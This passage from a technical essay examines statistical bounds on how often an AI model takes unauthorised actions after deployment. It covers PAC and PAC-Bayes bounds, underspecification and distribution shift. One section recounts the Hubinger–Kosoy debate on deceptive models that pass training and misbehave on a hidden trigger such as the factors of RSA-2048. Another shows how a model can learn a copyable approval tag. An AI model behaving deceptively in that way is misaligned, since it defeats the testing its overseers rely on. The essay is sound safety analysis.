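The union bound also holds when the shares of δ are unequal. Suppose the lab expects one of its twenty versions to be the best and, before testing, gives it half of δ. The other nineteen split the rest equally. If the favourite passes all 3,000 tests, its ceiling is 0.12%, compared with 0.20% with equal shares. If one of the others passes them all, its ceiling is 0.22%, so a wrong guess raises the ceiling only slightly.

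More generally, the lab can give each hypothesis h a share P(h), as long as the shares add up to at most 1 and the lab fixes them before it sees the data. A bound in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook then has ln(1/P(h)) in place of ln|H|. The lab can set the shares by description length. If it chooses a code in which no description is the beginning of another, it can give every hypothesis with a C-bit description a share of 2^(−C). The term is then 0.69 × C, however many parameters the hypothesis has, so even a huge network counts as simple if it fits into a small file.

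Lotfi and colleagues used this idea to derive the first non-vacuous bounds for language models. They started from random weights that a short program can reproduce, and changed them during training only along a limited number of random directions. The description then needed little more than the distance moved in each direction, rounded and compressed. They counted each document as one example because the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a document are not independent. They also mixed a little uniform guessing into the model's predictions, since the usual loss for language models can otherwise be arbitrarily large.

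For a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, they proved that the model gets at most 96.41% of next tokens wrong, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. Their bound on the usual measure, the average number of bits needed to encode a token, was 12.12, compared with 15.62 for random guessing. This was a mathematical breakthrough, but the compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. It needed 10.53 bits per token on held-out documents, while an ordinary model of the same design needed 4.35. The bound for the ordinary model was 70.76 bits, which is vacuous.

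Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, obtained much stronger bounds by counting tokens instead of documents. They bound the average loss when the contexts in the training text stay fixed and each next token is drawn afresh. The model's description length per training token, in nats, is the number of parameters per token times the bits per parameter times ln 2. Developers who split compute efficiently between model size and data train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so at three bits per parameter the description length is about 0.1 per token. Because the bound also accounts for how much the loss varies, its largest term grows in proportion to this length instead of its square root.

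Finzi and colleagues report that, in a typical case, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The training loss is about 2 nats, and random guessing among 50,000 tokens gives about 11. They also evaluated the bound on Pythia, a family of open models, compressed to four bits per parameter. The bound improved as the models grew, but they left out the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, because it did not compress properly.

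This result is more relevant to real systems than the GPT-2 bounds because models at four bits per parameter are usable. But the guarantee covers only new tokens in old contexts, not new documents, even from the same source. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that going from single tokens to whole sequences needs more work, and that the quality of a model's writing may matter more than its loss on natural text. An unauthorised action usually follows from a long sequence of the assistant's own outputs, so a bound on next-token loss gives no ceiling on *a*.

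### PAC-Bayes bounds and robot policies

A PAC-Bayes bound applies to a system that picks its hypothesis at random. Before seeing the data, the lab fixes a *prior*, a distribution over hypotheses. It then uses the data to choose another distribution, the *posterior*, and draws a hypothesis from it each time it needs an answer. The bound gets looser as the *KL divergence* of the posterior from the prior grows. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a hypothesis's posterior probability to its prior probability, averaged over the posterior.

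If the prior is uniform over a finite class and the posterior puts all its probability on one hypothesis, the KL divergence is ln|H|, as before. But many settings of a network's weights give almost the same behaviour, and a posterior that spreads over all of them has a smaller KL divergence from the prior.

Tasdighi, Haussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates*, use a standard form of the theorem. Let â and a now be the average sample loss and the average risk of hypotheses drawn from the posterior. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

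kl(â, a) ≤ ( KL + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m,

where kl(â, a) = â ln(â/a) + (1 − â) ln((1 − â)/(1 − a)) measures the gap between the two averages.

The proof starts with one fixed hypothesis, for which the expected value of e^(m × kl) over random samples is at most 2√m. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds after averaging over the prior. By Markov's inequality, this prior average exceeds 2√m/δ with probability at most δ. For every posterior at once, the posterior average of any quantity is at most the KL divergence of the posterior from the prior plus the logarithm of the prior average of the quantity's exponential. Applying this inequality to m × kl and dividing by m gives the theorem, because kl of the averages is never larger than the average of kl.

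With 3,000 clean tests, the bound is about 0.26% if the posterior equals the prior, and each unit of KL divergence adds about 0.03 percentage points. A prior that already resembles the final system therefore gives a lower bound. The lab can build such a prior from part of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

Roboticists took an early interest in such bounds because collecting data with physical robots is slow. *PAC-Bayes Control* (2018) derived guarantees for learned policies that steer a simulated robot around obstacles or grasp objects, and described them as the first of their kind for robots with complicated dynamics and rich sensors. Tasdighi and colleagues trained policies for five simulated robots, including a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. They froze each policy and ran it for 100 episodes, which they split into portions of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50. They used the posterior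 from each portion as the prior for the next.

For the fully trained ant policies, the six-step bounds were between 0.068 and 0.078, while the errors on 100 fresh episodes were between 0.038 and 0.044. For the humanoid, the bounds were about two to three times the measured errors. These bounds are far closer to the measured errors than those for language models. The bounds were much looser for some policies from early in training, including one for a hopping robot with a bound of 2.85 and a measured error of 0.155. Tasdighi and colleagues conclude that more steps generally tighten the bound, but in their detailed results, a single split of the data into halves gave a tighter bound for 20 of the 25 fully trained policies.

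These bounds limit how inaccurately a second network predicts the policy's total reward, not how often the robot falls over. A policy that always fell at the third step could have an excellent certificate, because its reward would be easy to predict. The independence assumption is also doubtful. Tasdighi and colleagues kept only every third or fifth time step to reduce the correlation between samples, but steps from the same episode are still related, as are test tasks that a lab rewords from one template.

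### What a class bound adds to a held-out test

A class bound adds nothing when a finished system is tested on a fresh set of tests. The ceiling is 0.1% regardless of how many parameters the assistant has.

A class bound is useful when the lab has reused the tests to choose the system. Suppose the lab revises the assistant up to twenty times, learns from each run only whether all 3,000 tasks passed, and stops at the first run where they did. Every earlier run gives the same answer, "no", so the results cannot influence which version the lab tries next. The lab could therefore have written down all twenty versions in advance, so the ceiling of 0.2% still applies.

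If engineers read the failed tasks before they write the next version, counting the versions they tried is not enough, because other failures would have led to other versions. The lab can still use description length by treating each new version as the original assistant plus a patch. After a clean run on the old tests, the ceiling is about 1% for a 40-bit patch and 23% for a 1,000-bit patch, which is about 125 characters of text. A clean run on 3,000 fresh tests would bring the ceiling back to 0.1% for a patch of any length, so fresh tests are the better choice when the lab can run them.

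The class also matters when measuring a shift. Two distributions may differ in ways that no hypothesis in the class can detect. *Discrepancy*, a distance that ignores such differences, is defined only relative to a class.

None of the theorems above accounts for a distribution shift on its own. Suppose one of the file filter's 20 attributes is whether the assistant has administrator rights, and the test distribution never includes a task with those rights. One rule in the version space forbids sending files when the assistant has administrator rights, and another is identical except that it ignores the attribute. The two rules agree on every input the test distribution can produce, so more examples from it would never distinguish them. If 1% of deployment tasks involve administrator rights, the rules could disagree on up to 10,000 of the million tasks. The realisable theorem gives both rules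 the same guarantee, and the learner's inductive bias determines which one it returns.

Caprio, Sultana and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Learning Theory*, extend the finite-class theorems to a set of distributions. They construct the set from several training sets, each drawn from its own distribution. The classical theorems are special cases of their results. The new assumption is that the set contains the distribution the system will meet next. Logs from a dozen similar companies might make that assumption believable for a thirteenth company, but they would be weak evidence about attackers who have not yet seen the assistant.

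## Representation bias and search bias

The *inductive bias* that determines which of the two file-filter rules the learner picks has two parts: the set of hypotheses the learner can return, and its preference among those that fit the training data.

### What a learner can return and what it picks

Gordon and desJardins (1995), in *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, call the two parts representational and procedural bias. *Representation bias* comes from the language used to state the learner's rules and the features those rules can use. *Search bias*, their procedural bias, is the order in which the learner searches the resulting hypotheses, such as trying simple rules first. Rendell had earlier called search bias algorithmic bias.

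Gordon and desJardins describe a representation bias by its strength and correctness. The bias is strong if the hypothesis class it leaves is small, and correct if that class contains the right function, which makes the problem realisable. They describe a search bias by the steps that lead from one hypothesis to the next and by a ranking of the hypotheses. A step can lead to a hypothesis ranked lower than the current one.

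Their example is a learner that has to predict which blocks will stay put on a table. It sees a small blue cube that stays put and a small red sphere that rolls off. A learner that prefers rules about size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while one that prefers rules about shape may conclude that cubes are. Both rules fit the two observations, but they lead to different predictions for a small blue sphere.

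Two old learning algorithms each show one kind of bias almost in isolation (Riddle 1998, lecture notes). *Candidate elimination* keeps the entire version space without listing its members. It stores only the most specific and the most general hypotheses that fit the data, since every hypothesis between them also fits. Each new example removes the hypotheses that contradict it. The algorithm does not rank the remaining hypotheses, so its only bias is the choice of hypothesis class. A single wrong label can remove the right hypothesis and even leave the version space empty.

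*ID3* builds decision trees, which classify examples through a series of questions about their features. With enough questions, a tree can represent any function of those features, so the class of trees is complete. But ID3 starts with the feature that best separates the examples, adds questions only while examples with different labels remain grouped together, and never changes an earlier question. Riddle contrasts ID3, which searches only part of a complete class, from simple hypotheses to complex ones, with candidate elimination, which searches all of an incomplete class.

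Riddle considers a preference for some hypotheses more desirable than a restriction on which hypotheses the learner can consider. The usual reason is that a restriction can permanently rule out the correct hypothesis, whereas a learner with a bad preference can still reach it once the data contradict the hypotheses it prefers. This reasoning assumes that such data will arrive. If no test can contradict the preferred hypothesis, the learner will keep it, and the preference is as permanent as a restriction.

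### Authorised or tagged

Suppose each input to the assistant records whether a request is authorised and whether it carries a tag, such as an "approved" label that the employer's software attaches. The right rule is to act if the request is authorised. In every test, the software tags all authorised requests and no others.

Two yes-or-no facts allow 16 different rules. Once the tests have included a request with both properties and a request with neither, four rules still fit:

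| Rule | Tagged but not authorised | Authorised but not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Act if authorised | refuses | acts |
| Act if tagged | unauthorised action | needless refusal |
| Act if both | refuses | needless refusal |
| Act if either | unauthorised action | acts |

After release, attackers learn to copy the tag. Suppose a share b of deployment tasks now carries the tag without authorisation, and nothing else changes. "Act if authorised" has a deployment risk of 0, and "act if tagged" has a deployment risk of b. If b is 1%, the second rule leads to 10,000 unauthorised actions in the 1,000,000 tasks. Both rules would have passed every test, even if there had been three billion tests instead of 3,000.

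The PAC theorem holds throughout. The class contains the right rule, and with 3,000 examples the theorem bounds the test risk of every rule that fits them at about 0.19%. All four rules have a true test risk of zero, but the deployment risk of each is either 0 or b. Search bias alone determines which one the learner returns.

Both features separate the test requests perfectly, so ID3 splits on one of them and stops. A typical implementation would break the tie by the order in which a programmer listed the features, so the outcome would depend on that trivial detail. Candidate elimination over conjunctions keeps three of the four rules, since "act if either" is not a conjunction. If the three rules decide each request by majority vote, they refuse a tagged request without authorisation by two votes to one, and the attackers fail. This result is luck, because the vote depends on how many rules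 of each kind the class happens to contain.

A real assistant would probably find the tag easier to learn. Authorisation is rarely recorded as a single fact. It depends on who is asking, what the file contains and what the current policy permits, while the tag is one word in a fixed place. A seemingly desirable preference for simple rules would therefore favour the tag.

### The disagreement bound

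The example is a special case of a bound on deployment risk that holds for any hypothesis class. Let f be the right function, h the hypothesis the learner returned, and V the version space. Assume that f belongs to the class and gives the right answers both before and after release, and that every label in the data is correct. Then f never contradicts the data, so it belongs to V. Since h is wrong exactly where it differs from f,

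b(h) = Q(h ≠ f) ≤ max over g in V of Q(h ≠ g).

Each hypothesis that fits the data has some probability of disagreeing with h in deployment. The deployment risk of h is at most the largest of these probabilities. The proof does not assume independent draws and involves no δ, so the bound covers tests a lab wrote by hand as well as tests it sampled at random, which is unusual among the bounds so far. However, the right-hand side contains Q, so nobody can evaluate it from the tests.

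The class and the data alone cannot give a tighter upper bound on the risk of h, because any member of V could be the right function, including the one that disagrees with h the most. Choosing a different h can at most halve the bound. Suppose g and g′ both fit the data and disagree on a share D of deployment inputs. Any answer on one of those inputs contradicts at least one of them, so the risk of h if g is right and its risk if g′ is right add up to at least D. One of these risks is therefore at least D/2, and no learner that must answer every input can guarantee a lower risk. A system that may refuse inputs on which the fitting hypotheses disagree can avoid some of these errors.

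The bound is b for both "act if tagged" and "act if authorised", because it does not depend on why the learner chose a rule. The true risk is b for the first rule and 0 for the second.

At the other extreme, suppose the class contains every function of the inputs. For any h, the version space then includes a function that agrees with h on every input in the data and disagrees with it on all others. The bound therefore equals the probability that a deployment input is not in the data. An assistant's inputs include whole mail threads and file systems, so almost every deployment input is new, and the bound is close to 1.

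As Gordon and desJardins summarise the *no-free-lunch* results, no learner beats another when performance is averaged uniformly over all possible problems. For yes-or-no answers, this is because exactly half of all the functions that fit the data answer "yes" on any given new input, so either answer is wrong for half of them. Gordon and desJardins add that one learner can still be better than another for a particular distribution of problems. Real problems are not a uniform draw from all functions, so the theorems do not rule out successful learning, but any claim to do well on new inputs depends on an assumption about which functions are likely.

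A smaller class can greatly lower the bound. If the lab hides the tag from the learner, "act if authorised" is the only rule that fits the tests, so the version space has a single member and the bound is zero. Gordon and desJardins illustrate this kind of restriction with an expert who does not know the right rule but knows which 50 of 200 features matter.

If the lab hides the authorisation record instead, only one rule fits the tests, and the formula again gives zero. But that rule is now "act if tagged", whose true deployment risk is b. The class no longer contains the right rule, so the premise of the proof is false. No test would show this, because "act if tagged" passes all of them. A strong restriction therefore gives a low bound even when it excludes the right rule.

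More varied tests can also shrink the version space. One test request with a tag but no authorisation removes the rules "act if tagged" and "act if either". The two remaining rules differ only on authorised requests without a tag, which do not occur in this deployment, so this one test lowers the bound from b to zero. But somebody has to think of the test, because random draws will probably miss such requests if they are rare.

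The single task is so effective because the class has only 16 members. A neural network can also represent "act if tagged, except for this one request". *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) describes a similar pattern in image classifiers, which learn one shared rule for the examples that follow a shortcut and memorise the exceptions individually. Ordinary training makes poor use of those exceptions. On Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, it reaches 57.3% accuracy on the worst group. The paper's method finds probable exceptions in the training data and gives them more weight in a second round of training, which raises the figure to 80.8%. With the true group labels, it is 85.8%.

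### The Hubinger–Kosoy exchange

In 2021 Evan Hubinger and Vanessa Kosoy, two AI safety researchers, debated whether realisability protects against a *deceptive* model, one that behaves well during training to further some other goal and misbehaves later. They meant different things by realisability.

Kosoy proposed training a system only in simulated environments drawn from a prior that favours simple ones, such as a prior that gives shorter programs more weight and limits their computing time. Her version of realisability lets developers treat the real environment as one more draw from the same prior. If the system runs in n such environments, each for as long as the planned deployment, the probability of a failure after release can fall to the order of 1/n.

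This is the zero-failure bound with an entire deployment as a single test. For the assistant, each test would consist of 1,000,000 tasks. After 59 tests without an unauthorised action, or 59 million tasks, the lab could say with 95% confidence that the chance of any unauthorised action during deployment is at most 5%. Testing tasks one at a time would take about as many tasks to reach the same bound, but Kosoy's version does not require the tasks within a deployment to be independent. It would therefore also cover a system that behaves well for 900,000 tasks and then starts to misbehave. Kosoy conceded that the amount of testing would be prohibitive, though not exponentially large.

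Hubinger replied that having the correct model in the class doesn't help much if the search finds a deceptive one first. He compared a deceptive agent with an aligned one, both of which plan towards a goal. The deceptive agent's goal can be very simple, because almost any goal can motivate an agent to behave well during training if it expects to benefit later. The aligned agent's goal has to include everything its developers want, which is likely to be complicated. If training tends to find the simplest model that fits, it will find the deceptive one.

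He also argued that tests might be unable to expose such a model. It could misbehave only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody had factored. Developers could not include this trigger in a test because they didn't know the factors. In practice, the trigger could be the date or a recent news story, which any system that reads the internet could find.

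Kosoy accepted that this explains how a system could fail under a shift. But she assumes there is no shift, so there is no difference between training and deployment for a system to respond to. Hubinger agreed that, on her definition, the difficulty lies in the realisability assumption, and doubted that a competitive system could satisfy it.

For Hubinger, realisability means only that the correct model has some non-zero prior probability. The authorised-or-tagged example meets that condition, but the deployment risk can still be b. Kosoy's premise is much stronger, since it makes the deployment risk equal to the test risk and search bias irrelevant to the guarantee. She also assumes independent environments and a scorer that recognises every failure. A weaker version of her premise gives a weaker guarantee, which gets worse in proportion as the prior probability of the real environment falls.

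Hubinger's argument assumes that the system can detect a difference between the tests and deployment, and that the search reaches a deceptive model before the correct one. The first assumption seems easy to accept for an assistant that reads live mail and web pages, because a simulation can't include news that hasn't happened yet. The second rests on an informal comparison of how complicated two kinds of goal are. Kosoy disputed it, arguing that if training is powerful enough to produce a deceptive model, which must know that its bad predictions are false, it should also be able to produce one that uses the same knowledge honestly.

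### Models that score the same and behave differently

Search bias matters partly because the hypotheses that ordinary training can reach often behave differently after release. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues showed this in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on fresh data from the training distribution.

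They distinguish this from a conflict between the tests and the intended use. An example of such a conflict is a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The marks reflected the surgeons' judgement, so a model that used them did better on the tests than one that ignored them. In the authorised-or-tagged example, by contrast, the tag adds no information to the authorisation record, so the right and wrong rules score equally well on the tests.

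The problem appears even in an epidemic model with two parameters, the rate β at which an infected person infects others and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. If it is 0.2 per day, β = 0.3 with D = 10 fits the early data as well as β = 0.7 with D = 2, but about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found that the starting value of D determined which forecast their fitting procedure returned.

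They then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet photographs, changing only the *random seed*, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the data. They did something similar with 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, and tested both groups on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
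|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Disagreement between two copies on ImageNet | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| The same, for classes shared with ObjectNet | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Disagreement between two copies on ObjectNet | 50.9% | 25.3% |

Part of the increase in disagreement is unsurprising, because models that make more errors have more chances to differ. The results on artificially damaged ImageNet pictures are stronger evidence. On heavily pixelated pictures, the accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation of 2.4 percentage points, compared with about 0.1 on the originals. A copy's accuracy on the originals barely predicted its accuracy on the damaged pictures, so a lab that released the copy with the best test score would be choosing more or less at random with respect to accuracy on damaged pictures.

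Disagreement also gives a lower limit on risk without any labels. Two copies that give different answers to the same input cannot both be right, so their error rates add up to at least their rate of disagreement. If two versions of the assistant disagree about whether 2% of logged tasks are authorised, their average error rate is at least 1%. Agreement doesn't show that the risk is low, because copies can make the same mistake. On ObjectNet the lower limit for ResNet-50 is about 25%, but the error rate was 74%. These figures imply that two copies gave the same wrong answer on at least 23% of the pictures. All 50 copies share most of their search bias, and 50 copies of the assistant could all have learned the tag.

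Language models have shown differences more like those in the tagged example. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model from 2018, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The models' scores correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured how strongly each model associated professions with women or men. These associations correlated with the actual share of women in each profession at between 0.3 and 0.7, depending on the model. The 100 models did the task about equally well but differed in how much they relied on gender.

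These results are six years old, and later findings are more mixed. In *PolyPythias* (2025), Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues compared ten pretraining runs for each of five sizes of language model and found some outliers; a later review describes the training dynamics as otherwise broadly stable. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025), Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel measured how much the predictions of such runs differ at each stage of training. The runs first become more alike, then diverge sharply, and later slowly converge again. Larger models reconverge faster and the smallest never do, which suggests that scale reduces dependence on the seed. But the runs agreed less on rare words than on common ones, which is discouraging for a lab that worries about rare inputs. The largest PolyPythias models had only 410 million parameters, and a lab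 can hardly afford to train a frontier model fifty times to repeat the experiment.

Fine-tuned copies of a model can differ even on the original distribution. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) shows a case in which two fine-tuned copies of a language model both have 60% accuracy but make the same prediction on only 20% of the test items. That is the lowest overlap possible at this accuracy, so the case is probably not typical, but it illustrates how much models with the same average accuracy can differ. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a workshop paper on medical imaging, argues that researchers need stronger evidence to claim that one model beats another once they account for variation between seeds.

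Richer training data may reduce the ambiguity. In *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), models trained on both labels and the reasons for them agreed with each other consistently, while models trained on labels alone needed large datasets to do so. For the assistant, a training example might state that a request is permissible because the finance director approved it. A rule that relies on the tag would not fit that explanation, even if it still gave the right answer.

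### What gradient descent prefers

Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error fastest. In simple models, mathematicians can say exactly which hypothesis it returns among those that fit the training data. The authorised-or-tagged example is simple enough to work out by hand.

Let A be +1 if a request is authorised and −1 if it is not, and let T record the tag in the same way. Give the tag a strength s, which says how large a signal it produces compared with authorisation. The model computes the score

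w₁A + w₂sT

and acts if the score is positive. Training adjusts the weights w₁ and w₂ to make the score +1 for requests it should accept and −1 for the others. Because A and T always agree in the data, any weights with w₁ + s·w₂ = 1 fit perfectly, and there are infinitely many.

Every training input is either (1, s) or (−1, −s), so every step of gradient descent changes the weights along the line through (1, s). If they start at zero, they stay on that line and end at

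w₁ = 1/(1 + s²), w₂ = s/(1 + s²).

Of all the weights that fit, these have the smallest sum of squares. On a request with a tag but no authorisation, the score is

(s² − 1)/(s² + 1).

If the tag is the weaker signal (s < 1), the score is negative, the model refuses, and its deployment risk is 0. If the tag is stronger, the model acts, and its deployment risk is b. Recording the tag as 10 instead of 1, perhaps arbitrarily, would make a safe assistant unsafe without changing its test results.

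D'Amour and colleagues do a similar calculation for a network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and fixed. Gradient descent again finds the weights that fit the training data with the smallest sum of squares. Two networks with different random weights have almost the same test risk, but adding the same small change to every input can roughly triple the risk of either one while hardly affecting the other. The formulas give the exact risk in the limit of very large networks and datasets, but they assume that the right answer is a linear function of evenly spread inputs and that the shift is known.

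For networks that learn their own features, researchers have mainly proved that the networks favour shortcuts over the right features. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses very wide networks, which train almost like linear models. It shows that early in training, these networks learn a misleading feature faster than the right one if the misleading feature is common in the data and gives a stronger signal.

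LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a network trained on a task where the right answer depends on a combination of two features. The answer is "yes" if exactly one of them is present, so neither is informative without the other. A third feature, the shortcut, predicts the answer by itself. During training the shortcut competes with the combination and eventually suppresses it. They prove that the shortcut dominates when its correlation with the answer is as strong as possible. The tag's correlation is this strong in the tests, and authorisation usually depends on a combination of facts, so the theorem suggests that an assistant would tend to learn the tag. But their network is tiny, and applying the result to an assistant is an analogy.

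Training settings also influence the outcome. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) argues that taking larger steps in training makes networks less dependent on misleading features and easier to compress. Easier compression would tighten a description-length bound, but only for the test distribution. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) compares rules for updating the weights, and checks whether a network relies on a misleading cue by reversing the cue after training. A lab could run the same check on the assistant by tagging only the unauthorised requests, but only if it already suspects that the assistant relies on the tag.

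None of these results gives an upper bound on the deployment risk of a real assistant. The calculation with A and T gives one for its own example, but only because the example specifies every feature, the strength of each and the starting weights. For a model with billions of parameters, nobody can list the features that happen to agree in the tests, let alone prove which of them training will favour. Even in the two-feature example, b is unknown, and a lab can bound it only by assuming something about how far deployment differs from the tests.

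## Bounds when the size of the shift is known or assumed

If a lab can quantify the difference between the test distribution P and the deployment distribution Q, it can convert a ceiling on the test risk *a* into a ceiling on the deployment risk *b*. The deployment ceiling depends heavily on which measure of difference the lab uses. For example, the 0.1% ceiling from 3,000 clean tests becomes 1% under one assumption and 10% under a similar-sounding one.

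### Adding the total variation distance

Total variation distance limits how much the probability of any event can differ between P and Q. The failure region has probability *a* under P and *b* under Q, so

b ≤ a + TV(P, Q).

With a distance of 0.05, the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 5.1%, or 51,000 unauthorised actions in 1,000,000 tasks. Improving the bound requires further assumptions, because a shift of this size could move 5% of the tasks from harmless inputs into the failure region.

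Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version that also covers concept shift. It adds the share of inputs whose right answer changes, measured under whichever of the two distributions makes that share smaller. If a new policy changes the verdict on 1% of tasks, the ceiling becomes 6.1%. (Their formula contains twice the total variation distance, which is more than the argument needs.)

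Ben-David and colleagues point out that finite samples from arbitrary distributions do not give an accurate estimate of the distance. Almost every input to the assistant is new, so two samples would have no inputs in common whether they came from the same distribution or from completely different ones.

A lab can find a lower limit on the distance by training a classifier to recognise deployment tasks. If the classifier flags 12% of fresh deployment tasks but only 5% of fresh test tasks, the distance is at least 0.07, apart from sampling error. A small gap would not show that the distance is small, because the classifier may be weak. The bound requires an upper limit on the distance, which this method does not provide.

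### Multiplying by the density ratio

Now suppose that no input is more than w times as likely under deployment as under test. Each input in the failure region then adds at most w times as much to *b* as it does to *a*, and summing over the region gives

b ≤ w × a.

With w = 10 the ceiling is 1%, or 10,000 unauthorised actions.

When the test risk is tiny, the density ratio bound is much tighter than the total variation bound. If the lab runs 3 million clean tests, its ceiling on *a* falls to one in a million. The density ratio bound multiplies this by 10, giving one in 100,000, or about ten failures in the million tasks. The total variation bound adds 0.05, giving 5.0001%, so a thousand times as much testing has lowered that ceiling by only a tenth of a percentage point. Total variation distance limits how much probability moves but not where it goes, so a failure region that held a millionth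 of the test inputs may hold 5% of the deployment inputs. A limit on the density ratio rules this out, because anything very rare in the tests must stay rare after release.

This is a much stronger premise, and it fails if deployment contains inputs that the tests can never produce. Such an input has probability zero under P, so its density ratio is infinite. If the failure region consists entirely of such inputs, *a* is zero whatever *b* is.

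There is a useful compromise between adding and multiplying. Choose any w, and for each input take the part of its deployment probability that exceeds w times its test probability. If these excesses add up to r, then

b ≤ w × a + r.

The value of r is the total variation distance when w = 1, and zero when w is the largest density ratio. If 1% of deployment tasks are of entirely new kinds and no other task becomes more than ten times as common as in the tests, the ceiling is 2%.

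The lab can estimate w from logs of real use and from the sampling procedure for the tests, which it wrote and can inspect. As with the administrator tasks, broad categories can only understate the largest ratio. That ratio also tends to belong to the inputs that are rarest in the tests, for which the lab has the least data. If a kind of task never came up in 3,000 random tests, its share under P could be one in 2,000 or one in a billion, and the ratio would change accordingly.

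### Averaging the squared ratio

When a few inputs have very large density ratios and the rest have ratios near 1, an average can be more informative than the maximum. Let M be the average of the squared density ratio under the test distribution. The ratio itself always averages 1 under that distribution, so M − 1 is its variance, as *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* (2019) notes for the corresponding ratio of label probabilities.

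The deployment risk equals the average, under the test distribution, of the ratio times the loss. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product to the square root of the product of the average squares. Squaring a loss of 0 or 1 leaves it unchanged, so its average square is *a*, and

b ≤ √(M × a).

With M = 10 this gives √(10 × 0.001), or 10%.

M can never exceed the largest ratio, so a lab that knows w = 10 also knows M ≤ 10, but it should use w and get 1%. The formula is also wasteful for small shifts. Without any shift M is 1, and the formula still raises 0.1% to 3.2%. Applying the same inequality to the deviations of the ratio and the loss from their averages fixes this:

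b ≤ a + √((M − 1) × a × (1 − a)).

This equals *a* when there is no shift, but at M = 10 it is still 9.6%.

Averages of higher powers of the ratio give bounds between those from the average square and the maximum. If deployment consists of tasks from one tenth of the test distribution, in the same proportions as before, each becomes ten times as common. The average square of the ratio is then 10 and the average cube is 100. The ceilings are 10% from the squares, 4.6% from the cubes and 1% from the maximum. *Rényi divergences* are a family of measures based on these averages. *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) uses them to extend guarantees for predictors built from several data sources to any deployment distribution, including one that is not a mixture of the sources.

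The earlier example with administrator tasks shows how the choice of measure matters. Assume that only their share changes, and that the test ceiling is 0.1%:

| Administrator tasks, tests → deployment | Ceiling from total variation | Ceiling from the largest ratio | Ceiling from the mean squared ratio, √(M × a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% → 3% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| 0.001% → 1% | 1.1% | 100% | 10.5% |
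| none → 1% | 1.1% | none | none |

All the ceilings in a row hold at the same time, so the lab can use the lowest.

The mean squared ratio is more useful to someone who trains on weighted examples than to someone with a clean test run. In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) describe unbounded ratios as the more common case and prove guarantees for them under the weak assumption that the mean squared ratio is finite. They also show simple cases in which weighting fails.

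Such guarantees must hold for any loss between 0 and 1, so they are loose for rare failures. *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts* gives a formula for the gap between a weighted sample average and the true risk. With 3,000 tests, 95% confidence and both w and M equal to 10, the formula allows a gap of about 16 percentage points. Multiplying the upper bound from the clean run by w gives a bound of 1% from the same data.

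### Discrepancy and the Ben-David bound

Total variation distance counts every difference between P and Q, including differences that have no effect on the system. If deployment mail uses a new font, the distance could be close to 1, although a filter that never looks at fonts would treat every message as before. *Discrepancy* counts only differences that affect how often two hypotheses in the class H disagree:

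disc(P, Q) = max over g and h in H of |P(g ≠ h) − Q(g ≠ h)|.

*Domain Adaptation* (2009), also by Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, introduced the name "discrepancy" and extended the idea to general losses. It builds on earlier work by Ben-David's group, whose class-relative distance d is twice the discrepancy for yes-or-no answers.

To turn this into a bound, let h* be the hypothesis in the class with the smallest sum of test risk and deployment risk, and call that sum λ. For any hypothesis h in the class,

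b(h) ≤ b(h*) + Q(h ≠ h*)

≤ b(h*) + P(h ≠ h*) + d/2

≤ b(h*) + a(h*) + a(h) + d/2.

The first step holds because h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or the two differ. The second replaces disagreement in deployment with disagreement in the tests, and by definition these differ by at most d/2. The third holds because h and h* can differ only where at least one of them is wrong. Since a(h*) + b(h*) = λ,

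b(h) ≤ a(h) + d/2 + λ.

If the file filter with 20 attributes has a test ceiling of 0.1%, a discrepancy of 2% and a λ of 1%, its deployment ceiling is 3.1%.

Unlabelled data can estimate the middle term because checking whether two rules disagree on a task doesn't require the right answer. The lab runs pairs of rules on test tasks and on logged deployment tasks, and looks for the pair whose rate of disagreement changes most. The theorem by Ben-David and colleagues allows for sampling error by adding

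4 × √((2D ln(2n) + ln(2/δ)) / n),

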